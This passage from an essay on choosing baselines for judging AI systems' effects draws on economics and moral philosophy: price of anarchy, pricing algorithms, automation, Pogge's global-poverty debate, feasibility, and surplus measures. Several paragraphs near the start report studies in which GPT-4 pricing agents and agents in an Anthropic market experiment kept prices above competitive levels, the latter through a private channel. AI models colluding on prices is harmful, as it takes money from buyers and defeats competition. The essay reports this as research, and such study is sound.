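| A plan for everyone's welfare | $20 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
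| Sellers who compete | $30 | $700 | $2,450 | $3,150 |
| Pricing algorithms that partly collude | $45 | $1,375 | $1,513 | $2,888 |
| A plan for sellers' welfare | $60 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |

Competition costs the sellers more than half of the profit they could make together. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,600/700, or about 2.3, if we count only the sellers' welfare, but 3,200/3,150, or less than 1.02, if we count everyone's. A consultant to the sellers could truthfully report that their pricing systems were badly uncoordinated, but coordinating them to maximize the sellers' profit would cost buyers $1,650. Anyone who claims that people would be better off if AI systems were coordinated therefore has to specify whose welfare the joint plan serves. Here, it serves everyone, including buyers.

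Economists who study pricing algorithms use both competition and monopoly as benchmarks. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measure where profits fall between the two:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the algorithms make, π_N the profit when each seller simply sets its best price given the others' prices, and π_M the profit under a joint monopoly. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. In the table above, the algorithms score (1,375 − 700)/(1,600 − 700) = 0.75.

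Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, with no means of communicating. In the main case, with two sellers, profits reached about 0.85 on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The algorithms had learned to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually return to high prices. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for a real shop.

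*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* compares German petrol stations' margins under pricing software with a baseline of human-set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In the 2020 version of the study, margins in places with two stations did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping managers to read demand. But if human managers were already keeping prices above the competitive level, the 28% understates how far the algorithms' prices were from it.

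Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, affected how high prices went. For buyers, these systems were too well coordinated, like the sellers in Anthropic's market experiment.

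### Agents that share a resource

Language-model agents often fail to coordinate when coordinating would help all of them. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had five agents fish from a shared lake. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the stock returns to 100 tonnes every time, and each agent catches 120 tonnes in a year. If each takes 20 tonnes in the first month, they empty the lake and can't catch any more.

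The agents could talk to each other, but most of the models tested still depleted the lake or a similar resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did much better when the researchers had them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may well manage a lake better. But in Anthropic's 2026 experiments, agents with no way to coordinate still flooded a job system with requests, which suggests that more capable models still need a way to coordinate.

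In *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) calculate a price of anarchy for simulated arguments about gun control and abortion, with starting opinions drawn from 5,199 Reddit comments. Some agents adjusted their opinions by a numerical rule, while others were language models that read and wrote messages. After each round, every agent connected to the five others whose stated views were closest to its own original view. An agent's penalty grew with its distance from its neighbours' opinions and from its own starting opinion.

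Populations of language models ended up less polarised than populations of rule-followers, but their price of anarchy was about five times as high. Half of the gap came from agents giving up their original positions. Whether that is a loss depends on why they gave them up, but this measure counts a person who changes sides after hearing a good argument as worse off, just like a person who gives in to pressure. The language models were also not instructed to minimise the cost, so their high price of anarchy may partly reflect a mismatch between the measure and what they were doing.

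### Firms that automate too much

A larger version of the problem may arise when firms replace workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that sell to the same people they employ. A firm that automates a job keeps all of the saved wages, but other firms bear most of the loss when the laid-off worker spends less.

Suppose ten firms share a market, and replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms $30,000 in profit between them, or $3,000 each. The firm that automates is $17,000 better off. If all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses $30,000, so the owners end up worse off along with the workers. In general, if automating saves a firm *s* and costs all *n* firms a combined *L*, each firm automates when *s* is greater than *L*/*n*, but firms as a group gain only when *s* is greater than *L*. More competition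 widens the gap between these two thresholds. Every owner could understand this and still automate, because a firm that held back alone would give up $17,000 and still suffer the losses that the others cause.

Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation would fix the problem. They conclude that a universal basic income would not, because it would leave each firm's incentive to automate unchanged. In the example, a tax of $27,000 per job would make each firm bear the cost it imposes on the other nine, and no firm would automate.

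The argument depends on *L* being large. If laid-off workers soon find equally good jobs, or if owners and customers spend what automation saves them, other firms lose little and the automating firms' choices may be right. A large loss of demand would require a general fall in employment, and the American payroll data show little sign of one so far. The model is therefore stronger evidence that firms could automate too much than that they already have.

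### Could anyone coordinate them?

The main objection to this baseline is that nobody could achieve it, so it seems an unfair standard for judging the systems that exist. To find the best split of traffic, a planner would need to know how each road responds to crowding, how much each driver's time is worth, and who is late for surgery. The planner would also have to make drivers follow the plan, even though 40% of them could save half an hour by ignoring it.

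Economists have long replied that a planner can charge people for the delay they cause and let them choose. Roughgarden presents a general result showing that such a charge leads drivers to the best split, just as assistants that counted this delay would. At the best split on the two roads, the delay a driver causes is 30 minutes, so the right toll on the side road equals the value of 30 minutes of a driver's time.

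The planner doesn't have to get the toll exactly right. The table assumes that drivers value time equally and that the city shares the revenue equally among all of them.

| Toll, in minutes of a driver's time | Share on side road | Average journey | Share of the 8-minute gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50 | none |
| 20 | 80% | 44 | 75% |
| 30 | 60% | 42 | 100% |
| 40 | 40% | 44 | 75% |
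| 50 | 20% | 50 | none |

A toll that is a third too high or too low still closes three quarters of the gap, and any toll between 10 and 50 minutes is better than none. But whether drivers benefit depends on how the city uses the revenue. With the 30-minute toll, each driver's travel time and any toll add up to 60 minutes. Each driver also gets back a share of the revenue worth 18 minutes, which reduces the net burden to 42. If the city kept the money and spent it on nothing useful, every driver would be worse off than with no toll.

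Some charges help even when the money collected counts as a loss. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* proves that for two parallel roads, well-chosen increases in cost can reduce the worst possible ratio from 4/3 to just over 1.19, even when those increases are counted. A flat toll would not do this on the two roads here, so the charges have to vary with traffic.

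Other rules require even less information. The operator of an overloaded job system could limit each agent to one request at a time without knowing what any job is worth. Google's experiment needed only a list of congested roads and one company with enough drivers to affect them. Such measures can clearly close some of the gap, but how much they can close in practice is a question about the best feasible alternative.

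Coordination between rival companies is harder. Route assistants from different makers would have to share where they plan to send people. A similar link between sellers could help sellers fix prices, as the private channel did in Anthropic's market experiment. A shared protocol would therefore have to limit what AI systems can tell each other, and someone outside the companies would have to check that the systems comply.

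## What counts as the best feasible alternative?

AI systems can fairly be judged against an alternative that includes a toll, or a protocol shared by rival companies, only if somebody could have introduced it. The best feasible alternative includes this limit by definition, but it is still unclear what "could" covers and who has to be able to act. Philosophers have long argued about both questions in a dispute over global poverty. World trade rules are a close precedent for a population of AI systems because many parties shape them, they affect nearly everyone, and average incomes have risen greatly under them.

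### Does the global economic order harm the poor?

Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, estimates that hunger, diarrhoea, malaria and other poverty-related causes kill 18 million people a year, about a third of everyone who dies. He blames much of this on rules about trade, loans and patents that rich countries impose. His test is whether the rules foreseeably produce an excess of severe poverty that is reasonably avoidable, where

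excess = poverty under the actual rules − poverty under a feasible alternative.

We can apply this test without knowing which people the alternative would have spared. Nobody can say who would have survived if Stalin had not imposed his economic policies of 1930–33, but Pogge thinks it is enough to know that feasible alternatives would have led to some 7 to 10 million fewer deaths.

He rejects the other baselines. A slaveholding society that enslaves fewer people each year still harms those it enslaves, so improvement on the past proves little. Comparing the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a continuation of the trade regime it replaced assumes that the old regime was harmless, as does comparing the Jim Crow laws with slavery. By the same reasoning, Burma's military rulers could claim to benefit the Burmese as long as the previous junta would have treated them worse. He also rejects comparison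 with the state of nature, meaning life without shared institutions, because philosophers describe that life in many different ways and because slavery would pass the test if slaves lived no worse than people would without such institutions.

Pogge's feasible alternatives are mostly modest changes to existing rules. Rich countries could lower their barriers to poor countries' exports, which by one United Nations estimate would have let those countries sell $700 billion more a year. Governments could also reward the inventors of essential drugs according to how much disease the drugs prevent, instead of granting them twenty-year monopolies. Inventors would then want their drugs to be cheap and widely copied.

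Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, replies that the global order has greatly benefited the poor. In 1820, three quarters of the world's population lived on less than the equivalent of a dollar a day, compared with slightly more than a fifth when he wrote. Between 1950 and 1999, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years, and infant deaths worldwide fell from 156 to 54 per thousand births. Risse doubts that anyone can say what the world would be like if Europeans had never conquered other continents, since that depends on the choices of people who were never born. He thinks a comparison with a fair state of nature can show that something is wrong, but not who is to blame. He is left with comparison to the past as the only usable benchmark, and by it he finds the order incompletely just rather than unjust.

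Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, draws a parallel with American slavery in 1845. Even if slaves had been eating better, suffering fewer whippings and making up a shrinking share of the population, their claim to freedom would have been no weaker. He adds that growing wealth makes poverty easier to avoid and therefore harder to excuse.

Pogge seems to have the stronger argument, partly because Risse's credit to the global order for the improvement sits uneasily with his own doubts. It assumes that people would have gained less without that order, which is the kind of claim he says nobody can assess. His doubts also apply much less to small reforms. He accepts, for example, that we can sensibly discuss how Poland would have developed outside the European Union. But changes to worldwide rules are harder to assess because there is no second world to compare ours with, and Pogge admits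 that solid evidence about their effects is scarce.

### Patten's dilemma

Even if a feasible alternative is the right kind of baseline, someone still has to decide how good that alternative should be. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, argues that Pogge's claim fails whether the standard is set high or low.

One option is to compare the actual order with fair rules, such as equal tariffs and no farm subsidies. Patten imagines that 2 million people a year would still die of poverty under such rules, compared with 18 million now. The actual order would then cause 16 million deaths a year, and even people who recognise no duty to help strangers would find it hard to deny that this is harm. But Patten thinks 2 million is not credible, because fair trade rules wouldn't make governments look after their poor, and even rich democracies often fail to.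 If, say, 13 million people would still die under fair rules, the order would cause only 5 million deaths. The rich would not be harming the other 13 million, who would die even if the harm stopped.

The other option is to compare the actual order with one in which nobody falls below a minimum standard of living, if such an order is feasible. Ending harm would then end severe poverty by definition. Patten objects that this baseline quietly assumes a duty to help. In his example, two countries called Rich and Poor trade under even rules, and some people in Poor fall below the minimum. Everyone there would rise above it if Rich kept its own markets open while letting Poor protect its industries. On this baseline, Rich harms Poor by insisting on even rules. But if Poor's wealthy citizens could solve the problem just as well through reforms at home, it seems unfair to say that Rich is the one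 doing the harm.

Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity between two duties. The duty not to take part in institutions that *generate* poverty resembles the duty not to kill, while the duty not to take part in institutions that *fail to prevent* poverty resembles the duty to rescue, which many people consider weaker. Daskal thinks that Pogge shifts from one duty to the other, but that some of the harm remains after this is corrected.

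These philosophers were not writing about AI, but the same dilemma applies to it. Suppose that AI companies could afford to give every poor patient a good medical chatbot, and don't. Patients are worse off than they would be if the companies did. It would be odd to say that the companies had harmed those patients, whereas a company that hid its chatbot's errors would harm patients by any reasonable standard. But Patten's objection is about blame. Comparing people's situation with a demanding but feasible alternative can still show how much better off they could be, without settling whose fault the shortfall is.

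### Nozick's low baseline and Cohen's objection

Too low a baseline can make almost any arrangement look harmless. The standard example comes from the theory of property. John Locke held that people may take unowned land if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defends a weaker condition, usually called the Lockean proviso, under which taking something is legitimate if people who can no longer use it freely are no worse off overall. He sees that this requires a baseline and asks, "no worse off than they would be how?" He leaves the full answer for later work but in practice compares private property with continued free use by everyone. Because private property makes a society so much more productive, he expects violations only in catastrophes, as when one person owns the last water hole in a desert.

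Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that continued free use is only one of the things that might have happened. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off the same land until A takes it and hires B to work on it. The numbers below replace the letters he uses for amounts of wheat, and are in bushels.

| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
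| Both go on using it freely | 10 | 10 |
| A takes it (the actual case) | 15 | 11 |
| B takes it and organises the work as well as A | 11 | 15 |
| B takes it and organises the work better than A | 17 | 13 |

B is one bushel better off than under free use, so A satisfies the proviso. But if B could have run the land just as well, A gets the larger share only because A moved first, and B may have held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, both are worse off than they could have been, and the proviso still protects A's claim. It would protect A even if B did all the organising after A took the land and A only collected the gains.

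Nozick himself looks beyond free use when he discusses patents, suggesting that they should expire after roughly the time someone else would have needed to make the same invention. If he counts what other people would have done there, it is hard to see why he should ignore what B would have done with the land. An AI company that compares its product only with a world without AI leaves out better alternatives in the same way.

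### Possible, affordable, attainable, and open to whom

To see what "feasible" might require, suppose three companies are ready to release AI agents that manage household finances. The agents save people money but also make expensive mistakes, most of which a year of testing would prevent. The scores below represent average welfare over the following decade and account for the cost of testing and the losses from waiting.

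| What the companies do | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Never release the agents | 100 |
| One company waits a year, and the others release now | 108 |
| All three release now (the actual case) | 110 |
| All three wait a year | 125 |
| All three release agents that never make mistakes | 150 |

Welfare is slightly lower when one company waits alone than when all three release now, because its customers move to the other two, whose agents are no safer, and its own agents never become widely used. Each company makes $10 billion if they all release now and $12 billion if they all wait, because fewer mistakes mean fewer refunds and lawsuits. A company that waits alone makes $4 billion, and one that releases while the others wait makes $15 billion. So every company would accept a delay that bound all three, but none would delay on its own. Pogge describes the same pattern among ordinary corporations,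 which often support laws that bind their whole industry but refuse to risk their position by holding back alone.

*Technical* limits rule out only the agents that never make mistakes. They also change over time. Wiens (2012), in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, points out that something impossible today may become possible if people prepare for it, in which case they may have a duty to prepare. If nobody yet knows how to test financial agents, the companies can't be blamed for skipping the tests, but they might be blamed for never trying to develop any. Options can also disappear. A month after the release, the companies can no longer delay it by a year, and the best remaining option might be a recall.

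*Affordability* is usually a matter of degree. An expensive test lowers the joint delay's score without making it impossible. If the expense of testing lowered welfare by another 20 points, the joint delay would score 105 and would no longer be better than releasing now. A separate rule against unaffordable options is needed only where nobody could raise the money.

*Political* limits are harder to judge, because they depend on what people are willing to do. Wiens thinks a tax is infeasible if too many legislators refuse to vote for it. But if unwillingness always made an option infeasible, people could escape any duty by refusing to do it. He therefore assumes that the person or group being judged is willing, and treats resistance from everyone else as a fact.

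This rule gives different results when we judge one company and when we judge all three together. Any one company can only wait alone or never release as an alternative, because the others' refusal to delay is a real obstacle. A joint delay is feasible for the three together, since the refusal is their own. Their joint decision therefore leaves people 15 points worse off than the best feasible alternative, while each company's own decision leaves people 2 points better off than if it had waited. Both results are correct, but a company acting alone can still propose a joint delay or lobby for a law, and it may deserve criticism if it never tried.

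Wiens also insists that anyone who calls a reform feasible must explain what now stands in its way and why that obstacle wouldn't block it, and he criticises Pogge's proposals on this point. For the financial agents, the obstacle is each company's fear of losing customers. A credible plan for a joint delay would therefore need more than an appeal to the companies' consciences. It would have to include inspections or penalties that remove the fear.

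### Ideal alternatives and the second best

Nobody should assume that the inspections would work perfectly. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the *nirvana approach*, in which analysts compare an existing institution with an ideal one and treat any difference as a failure. Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz replied that even if markets fall short of the ideal, a government wouldn't necessarily do better. He recommended comparing real institutions with each other, including their costs and the self-interest of the people who run them.

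The joint delay's score of 125 depends on thorough testing and full compliance. Suppose that under a real law inspectors miss some faults and one company cheats a little, so welfare reaches only 118. It is fairer to use 118, which is still 8 points above the actual outcome. Demsetz's advice also applies to defenders of the status quo, who sometimes compare clumsy regulators with a market in which customers spot every fault.

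A related mistake is to assume that moving partway towards an ideal must be an improvement. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed, in their *theorem of the second best*, that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy and can make things worse.

For example, suppose one company sells telemarketing campaigns in which AI agents make the calls. Each campaign costs $20 to run and does $50 of harm to the people it pesters. At a price of *p* dollars, businesses buy 100 − *p* campaigns. The market has two flaws: the company has no competitors, and it doesn't pay for the harm. The last column shows what the campaigns are worth to the businesses, minus running costs and harm. Any charge on the company goes to the public, so it cancels out of this total.

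| What the government fixes | Price | Campaigns | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | 40 | $400 |
| Only the monopoly | $20 | 80 | −$800 |
| Only the harm, with a $50 charge per campaign | $85 | 15 | $338 |
| Both | $70 | 30 | $450 |

Either repair alone makes things worse, because the two flaws partly cancel out. The monopoly's high price holds down the number of calls. Breaking up the monopoly doubles the number of campaigns, while adding the full charge cuts them to half the best number. If the government can't break up the monopoly, the right charge is $20 instead of $50. The company then raises its price to $70 and sells 30 campaigns, which yields the full benefit of $450. An analyst therefore can't find the best feasible alternative by listing the features of an ideal world and crossing out the unattainable ones.

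The same is true of the financial agents. Careful testing by all three companies is part of the best outcome, but if only one company waits, welfare falls from 110 to 108.

### Options that people could take but would not

Suppose now that the three companies can sign an agreement to wait, and each is able to keep it. But if they sign, they will break it after six months and release the agents in a rush. Welfare would then be 105, lower than if they had never signed. Is the full delay, with welfare at 125, still a feasible alternative?

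Moral philosophers discuss this problem through the example of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made well known in 1986. A journal asks the professor to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and he is able to accept and write it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than letting someone else do it. *Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. *Actualists* say he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted.

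Both views have awkward results. Under possibilism, the professor ought to accept the invitation, even though accepting would lead to the worst outcome. Actualism seems to let him escape a duty through his own laziness, and a more serious vice could excuse much worse conduct in the same way. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, soften this by holding that he ought to accept and write, even though he ought not to accept. These claims sound contradictory, but the first is about the best course open to him, and the second is about the best decision on the invitation, given how he would behave afterwards.

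For a possibilist, the companies' best alternative is to sign and keep the agreement, so releasing now leaves people 15 points worse off. For an actualist, signing would lead to a score of 105, so releasing now leaves people 5 points better off. Wiens's rule is roughly possibilist about the conduct of those being judged and roughly actualist about everyone else's. That seems right for assigning blame, since the companies can hardly defend themselves by saying they would have broken their word. A minister deciding whether to broker the agreement should think like an actualist, because the minister has to plan around the companies' bad faith.

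In practice nobody knows for certain whether the companies would keep their word. If they would with probability *s*, the expected welfare from an agreement is

125*s* + 105(1 − *s*) = 105 + 20*s*,

which is higher than 110 when *s* is above one quarter. An agreement with an even chance of holding is worth 115. It could therefore be worth attempting even if it were more likely to fail than to succeed, and inspections that raised *s* would make it more valuable.

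### How the verdict depends on the menu

The actual outcome scores 110 in every comparison below. Only the available options change, as they did when a delayed launch of superintelligence was added to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Whose options, and on what assumption | Best alternative to releasing now | Effect of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| One company, with the others releasing now | It waits alone: 108 | 2 points better |
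| All three companies, which would break an agreement | They sign and break it: 105 | 5 points better |
| A government that can pass an imperfect law | The law: 118 | 8 points worse |
| All three companies, if they would keep an agreement | They all wait: 125 | 15 points worse |
| Anyone, ignoring technical limits | Perfect agents: 150 | 40 points worse |

The last row is the easiest to reject, since nobody could have built those agents. The other four rows describe real choices by different people, or different assumptions about what those people would do.

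The options open to one party can also depend on another party's conduct. Suppose the government could pass its law only if the companies stopped lobbying against it, and they don't stop. The law is then infeasible for the government, which can't control the lobbying. By Wiens's rule it remains feasible for the companies, because the only obstacle is their own resistance, so only the government could reasonably say that it had no better option.

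## Should the comparison remove one AI system or all of them?

"Without AI" can describe three different changes. One person could stop using AI while everyone else keeps using it, one company could withdraw its product while its rivals keep selling theirs, or everyone could lose access to AI. An analyst who measures one of these changes and reports it as another can get the sign of the effect wrong, even with perfect data.

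### Two ways to measure what a product is worth

Bursztyn and colleagues developed a way to measure the difference in their study of TikTok and Instagram. Let *u*(1, *X*) be how well off a person is with a product when a share *X* of other people use it, and let *u*(0, *X*) be how well off the same person is without it. Both are in dollars, on a scale where *u*(0, 0), the value of a world in which nobody uses the product, is zero. If the product costs *p*, then for someone who uses it

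individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*),

whole-market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0) = *u*(1, *X*) − *p*.

Individual surplus compares having the product with being the only person to give it up. Whole-market surplus compares having it with a world where nobody does. It follows that

whole-market surplus = individual surplus + *u*(0, *X*).

The two measures therefore differ by *u*(0, *X*), the effect that other people's use has on someone without the product. If non-users lose when others use it, this term is negative and individual surplus overstates the product's benefit. If non-users gain, as unvaccinated people do when their neighbours get vaccinated, individual surplus understates the benefit. Whole-market surplus also counts people who never use the product, since their individual surplus is zero but their whole-market surplus is *u*(0, *X*).

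The formulas also work in minutes. In the two-road example, a driver who gives up the assistant while others keep it has a 60-minute trip instead of a 50-minute one, so individual surplus is 10 minutes. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, the trip would have taken 46.5 minutes without any assistants. A driver left without an assistant therefore loses 60 − 46.5 = 13.5 minutes, and whole-market surplus is 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 minutes.

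### TikTok, Instagram and maps

More than 1,000 American college students took part in the experiments in the summer of 2023. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users of each app how much money they would need to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, students chose whether they would rather have all the participants, including themselves, leave the app or keep things as they were, and said how much they would pay or accept for everyone to leave. The answers could have real consequences, because a computer would draw a payment at random and a student chosen to take part would leave the app for that payment only if it was at least as much as they had asked for.

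| App | Payment needed to leave alone | Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | Value of everyone having the app | Implied loss to someone left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 | $79 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 | $53 |
| Maps apps | $49 | $41 | $17 | $32 |

Individual surplus is the payment a user would need to quit the app while everyone else stays, and whole-market surplus is the value a user places on everyone having it. The average TikTok user would need $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Of TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay for everyone to quit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. Although they were a minority on Instagram, its average whole-market surplus is negative because the users who wanted everyone to quit felt more strongly than the rest.

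The TikTok figures make up a prisoner's dilemma, again with zero for a university where nobody uses the app:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students don't |
|---|---|---|
| This student uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| This student doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The student does better with TikTok whatever the others do. If everyone promised to leave, each student would gain $39 by going back. An agreement to leave would therefore need enforcement, because students who were only persuaded to quit on the same day might return.

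Bursztyn and colleagues included maps apps to check whether students would give negative answers about any digital product. The students did not, since the average whole-market surplus of maps was positive, but it was $32 below the individual surplus. Some of that gap may reflect real harm, because navigation apps can slow down other drivers. The rest may come from dislike of large technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. If the whole $32 came from attitudes like these, and they affected the social media answers equally, the corrected values would be positive, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. The evidence that people lose more by being left out of social media than by being left without maps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the platforms have negative value.

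The sample also limits the result. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part and passed the checks. The mass exit also never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at 45% on average. Four weeks without TikTok at one university is also very different from a world without TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly about a world without it, only 33% of TikTok users preferred that.

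### What AI is worth to one person at a time

The best-known estimate of what chatbots are worth uses individual surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American AI users in March 2026. They asked each one whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500, which they picked at random. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimate that the average user would need $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to

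$124.50 × 115 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year.

The typical user values AI much less than this average suggests, since half would give it up for about $11 a month. Most of the total comes from people who value it very highly. About 12% refused even $500, so the true average could be higher. But nobody in the survey received money or lost access, and hypothetical answers can differ from what people would do.

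The person answering the question is also the only one who gives up AI. A programmer who gives it up for a month still competes with programmers who have it, and may value it mostly for that reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they leave out effects on other people, good or bad.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of pressure among parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a $60 three-month AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Some parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answers. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did, a rise of about $11.

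Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the parents about the Turkish school experiment in which pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in exams. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did. They were, however, more likely to favour a ban, with 57% saying they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

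These results are compatible with the $172 billion estimate. A parent who buys the subscription and supports a ban is answering two different questions, just like a student who wants $55 to quit TikTok while others stay but would pay for everyone to quit. When more teenagers use AI, a parent may pay more because going without it has become worse, even if having it has become no better. If this explains the whole $11, a family with a subscription is no better off when 80% of teenagers use AI than when 20% do, but a survey of individual surplus would show that AI had become 60% more valuable to that family.

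The same could be true of part of the growth in the national estimate, which was $116 billion in the summer of 2025. Better models and a larger number of users presumably explain some of the increase. But some of it may come from people feeling less able to do without AI as others adopt it, and the survey can't distinguish this effect from improvements in the product.

Rising demand alone would not show that parents are trapped, since telephones also became more valuable as more people bought them and there were more people to call. Parents might also take other families' choices as a sign that AI is good. But in follow-up experiments, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not rate its quality significantly higher or become less willing to ban it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked parents who supported a ban why they let their own child use AI. The most common type of answer,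 given by about 20%, was that the child might otherwise fall behind.

Neither study measures the whole-market surplus of AI. The value survey leaves out the loss to people without AI, and the parents' study doesn't estimate the monetary value of a ban. The respondents in the second study were also parents rather than teenagers. Its questions were only about students, and parents who want AI out of schools may still want it at work.

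We can still work out how large the missing loss would have to be to change the verdict. The United States has about 206 million adults aged 18 to 64, of whom 115 million use AI by the survey's estimate and 91 million don't. Suppose that going without AI today leaves the average adult *L* dollars a month worse off than a world where nobody had it. The monthly whole-market surplus, in millions of dollars, is then

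115 × (124.50 − *L*) − 91 × *L*,

which is zero when *L* is about $70. For comparison, the students' answers implied a loss of $32 over four weeks for maps and $79 for TikTok. Nobody has measured *L* for AI. It could even be negative, if people who never use AI gain from cheaper goods or new medicines that others produce with it, and $172 billion would then be too low.

### Removing one company

Removing one company's product is different from removing all AI, because its users can switch to a rival. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would need to be paid to give up AI altogether. People who used several tools also didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that most people could replace one chatbot with another fairly easily.

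Suppose each of 115 million users has a favourite chatbot, and losing it would cost them $5 a month in inconvenience. If we remove one company at a time, restoring each before removing the next, the losses add up to 115 million × $5 × 12, or about $7 billion a year. The same people value having some chatbot at $172 billion. The $7 billion measures only the value of the differences between the products and leaves out the value of everything they have in common.

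Removing only one system can hide harm in the same way. Imagine a town whose newspaper has 15,000 subscribers and needs 10,000 to survive. Two free chatbots start summarising the local news, and 8,000 subscribers cancel. The newspaper closes and nobody reports on the town council any more. Average welfare falls from 100 to 90, even after counting the benefit of the free summaries. If either chatbot had never come out, its users would have gone to the other and the newspaper would still have closed.

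The counterfactual comparative account, applied to one chatbot at a time, implies that neither chatbot harmed anyone in the town. But with neither chatbot, welfare would still be 100. Philosophers call this an *overdetermined* harm. *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) describes it as a case in which a group of acts appears to harm someone although no single act does.

Removing one system at a time can mislead in other ways too. Suppose that one AI system collects people's personal details, another imitates their relatives' voices, and fraudsters need both. Removing either system would prevent all of the fraud, so adding the two results would count the same harm twice. Suppose instead that a hospital runs two AI alarms that watch the same patients. Either alarm alone would catch every emergency and raise welfare from 100 to 110, but running both causes false alarms that lower it to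 107. Removing either alarm would therefore raise welfare by 3, even though the two together raise it by 7 compared with having no alarm.

| Pair of systems | Effect of one, given the other | Sum of the two separate effects | Effect of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News chatbots | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Fraud tools | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Hospital alarms | −3 | −6 | +7 |

An evaluator who tested each system separately would miss the harm to the town, count the fraud twice and conclude that the hospital should have no alarms.

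A system can make a difference even if its effect on each person is too small to notice. In *What We Together Do*, a draft from 1988, Parfit imagines many people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for wounded men in a desert. One pint gives each man only a drop more, but it still adds a pint to what they drink in total. An extra pint makes no difference only once the cart is full. Route assistants in the two-road example are like pints added before the cart is full. A driver on the side road delays the other drivers by a combined 50 minutes, which among 10,000 drivers is 0.3 seconds each, too little for anyone to feel.

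### Can a group do harm when no member does?

Parfit (1984) argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Neil Feit later developed this idea into an account of harm. In its basic form, several events together harm someone if they are the smallest group of events such that the person would have been better off had none of them happened.

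This gives the expected answer for the newspaper. The town would have been better off without chatbots A and B, and removing only one of them would have changed nothing, so the two together are the smallest group that qualifies. Requiring the smallest group excludes systems that made no difference. The town would also have been better off without A, B and a chatbot that only suggests recipes, but the recipe chatbot isn't needed in the group.

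Petersson (2018) argues in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* that this rests on a mistake about what would have happened otherwise. He imagines a journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. The author would have been better off if neither had done so. But each reviewer would have recommended rejection whatever the other did. So if they had not both done so, one of them still would have, and the author would have been no better off. Petersson concludes that anyone who thinks harm must make a difference has to say that the two recommendations did no harm, even together.

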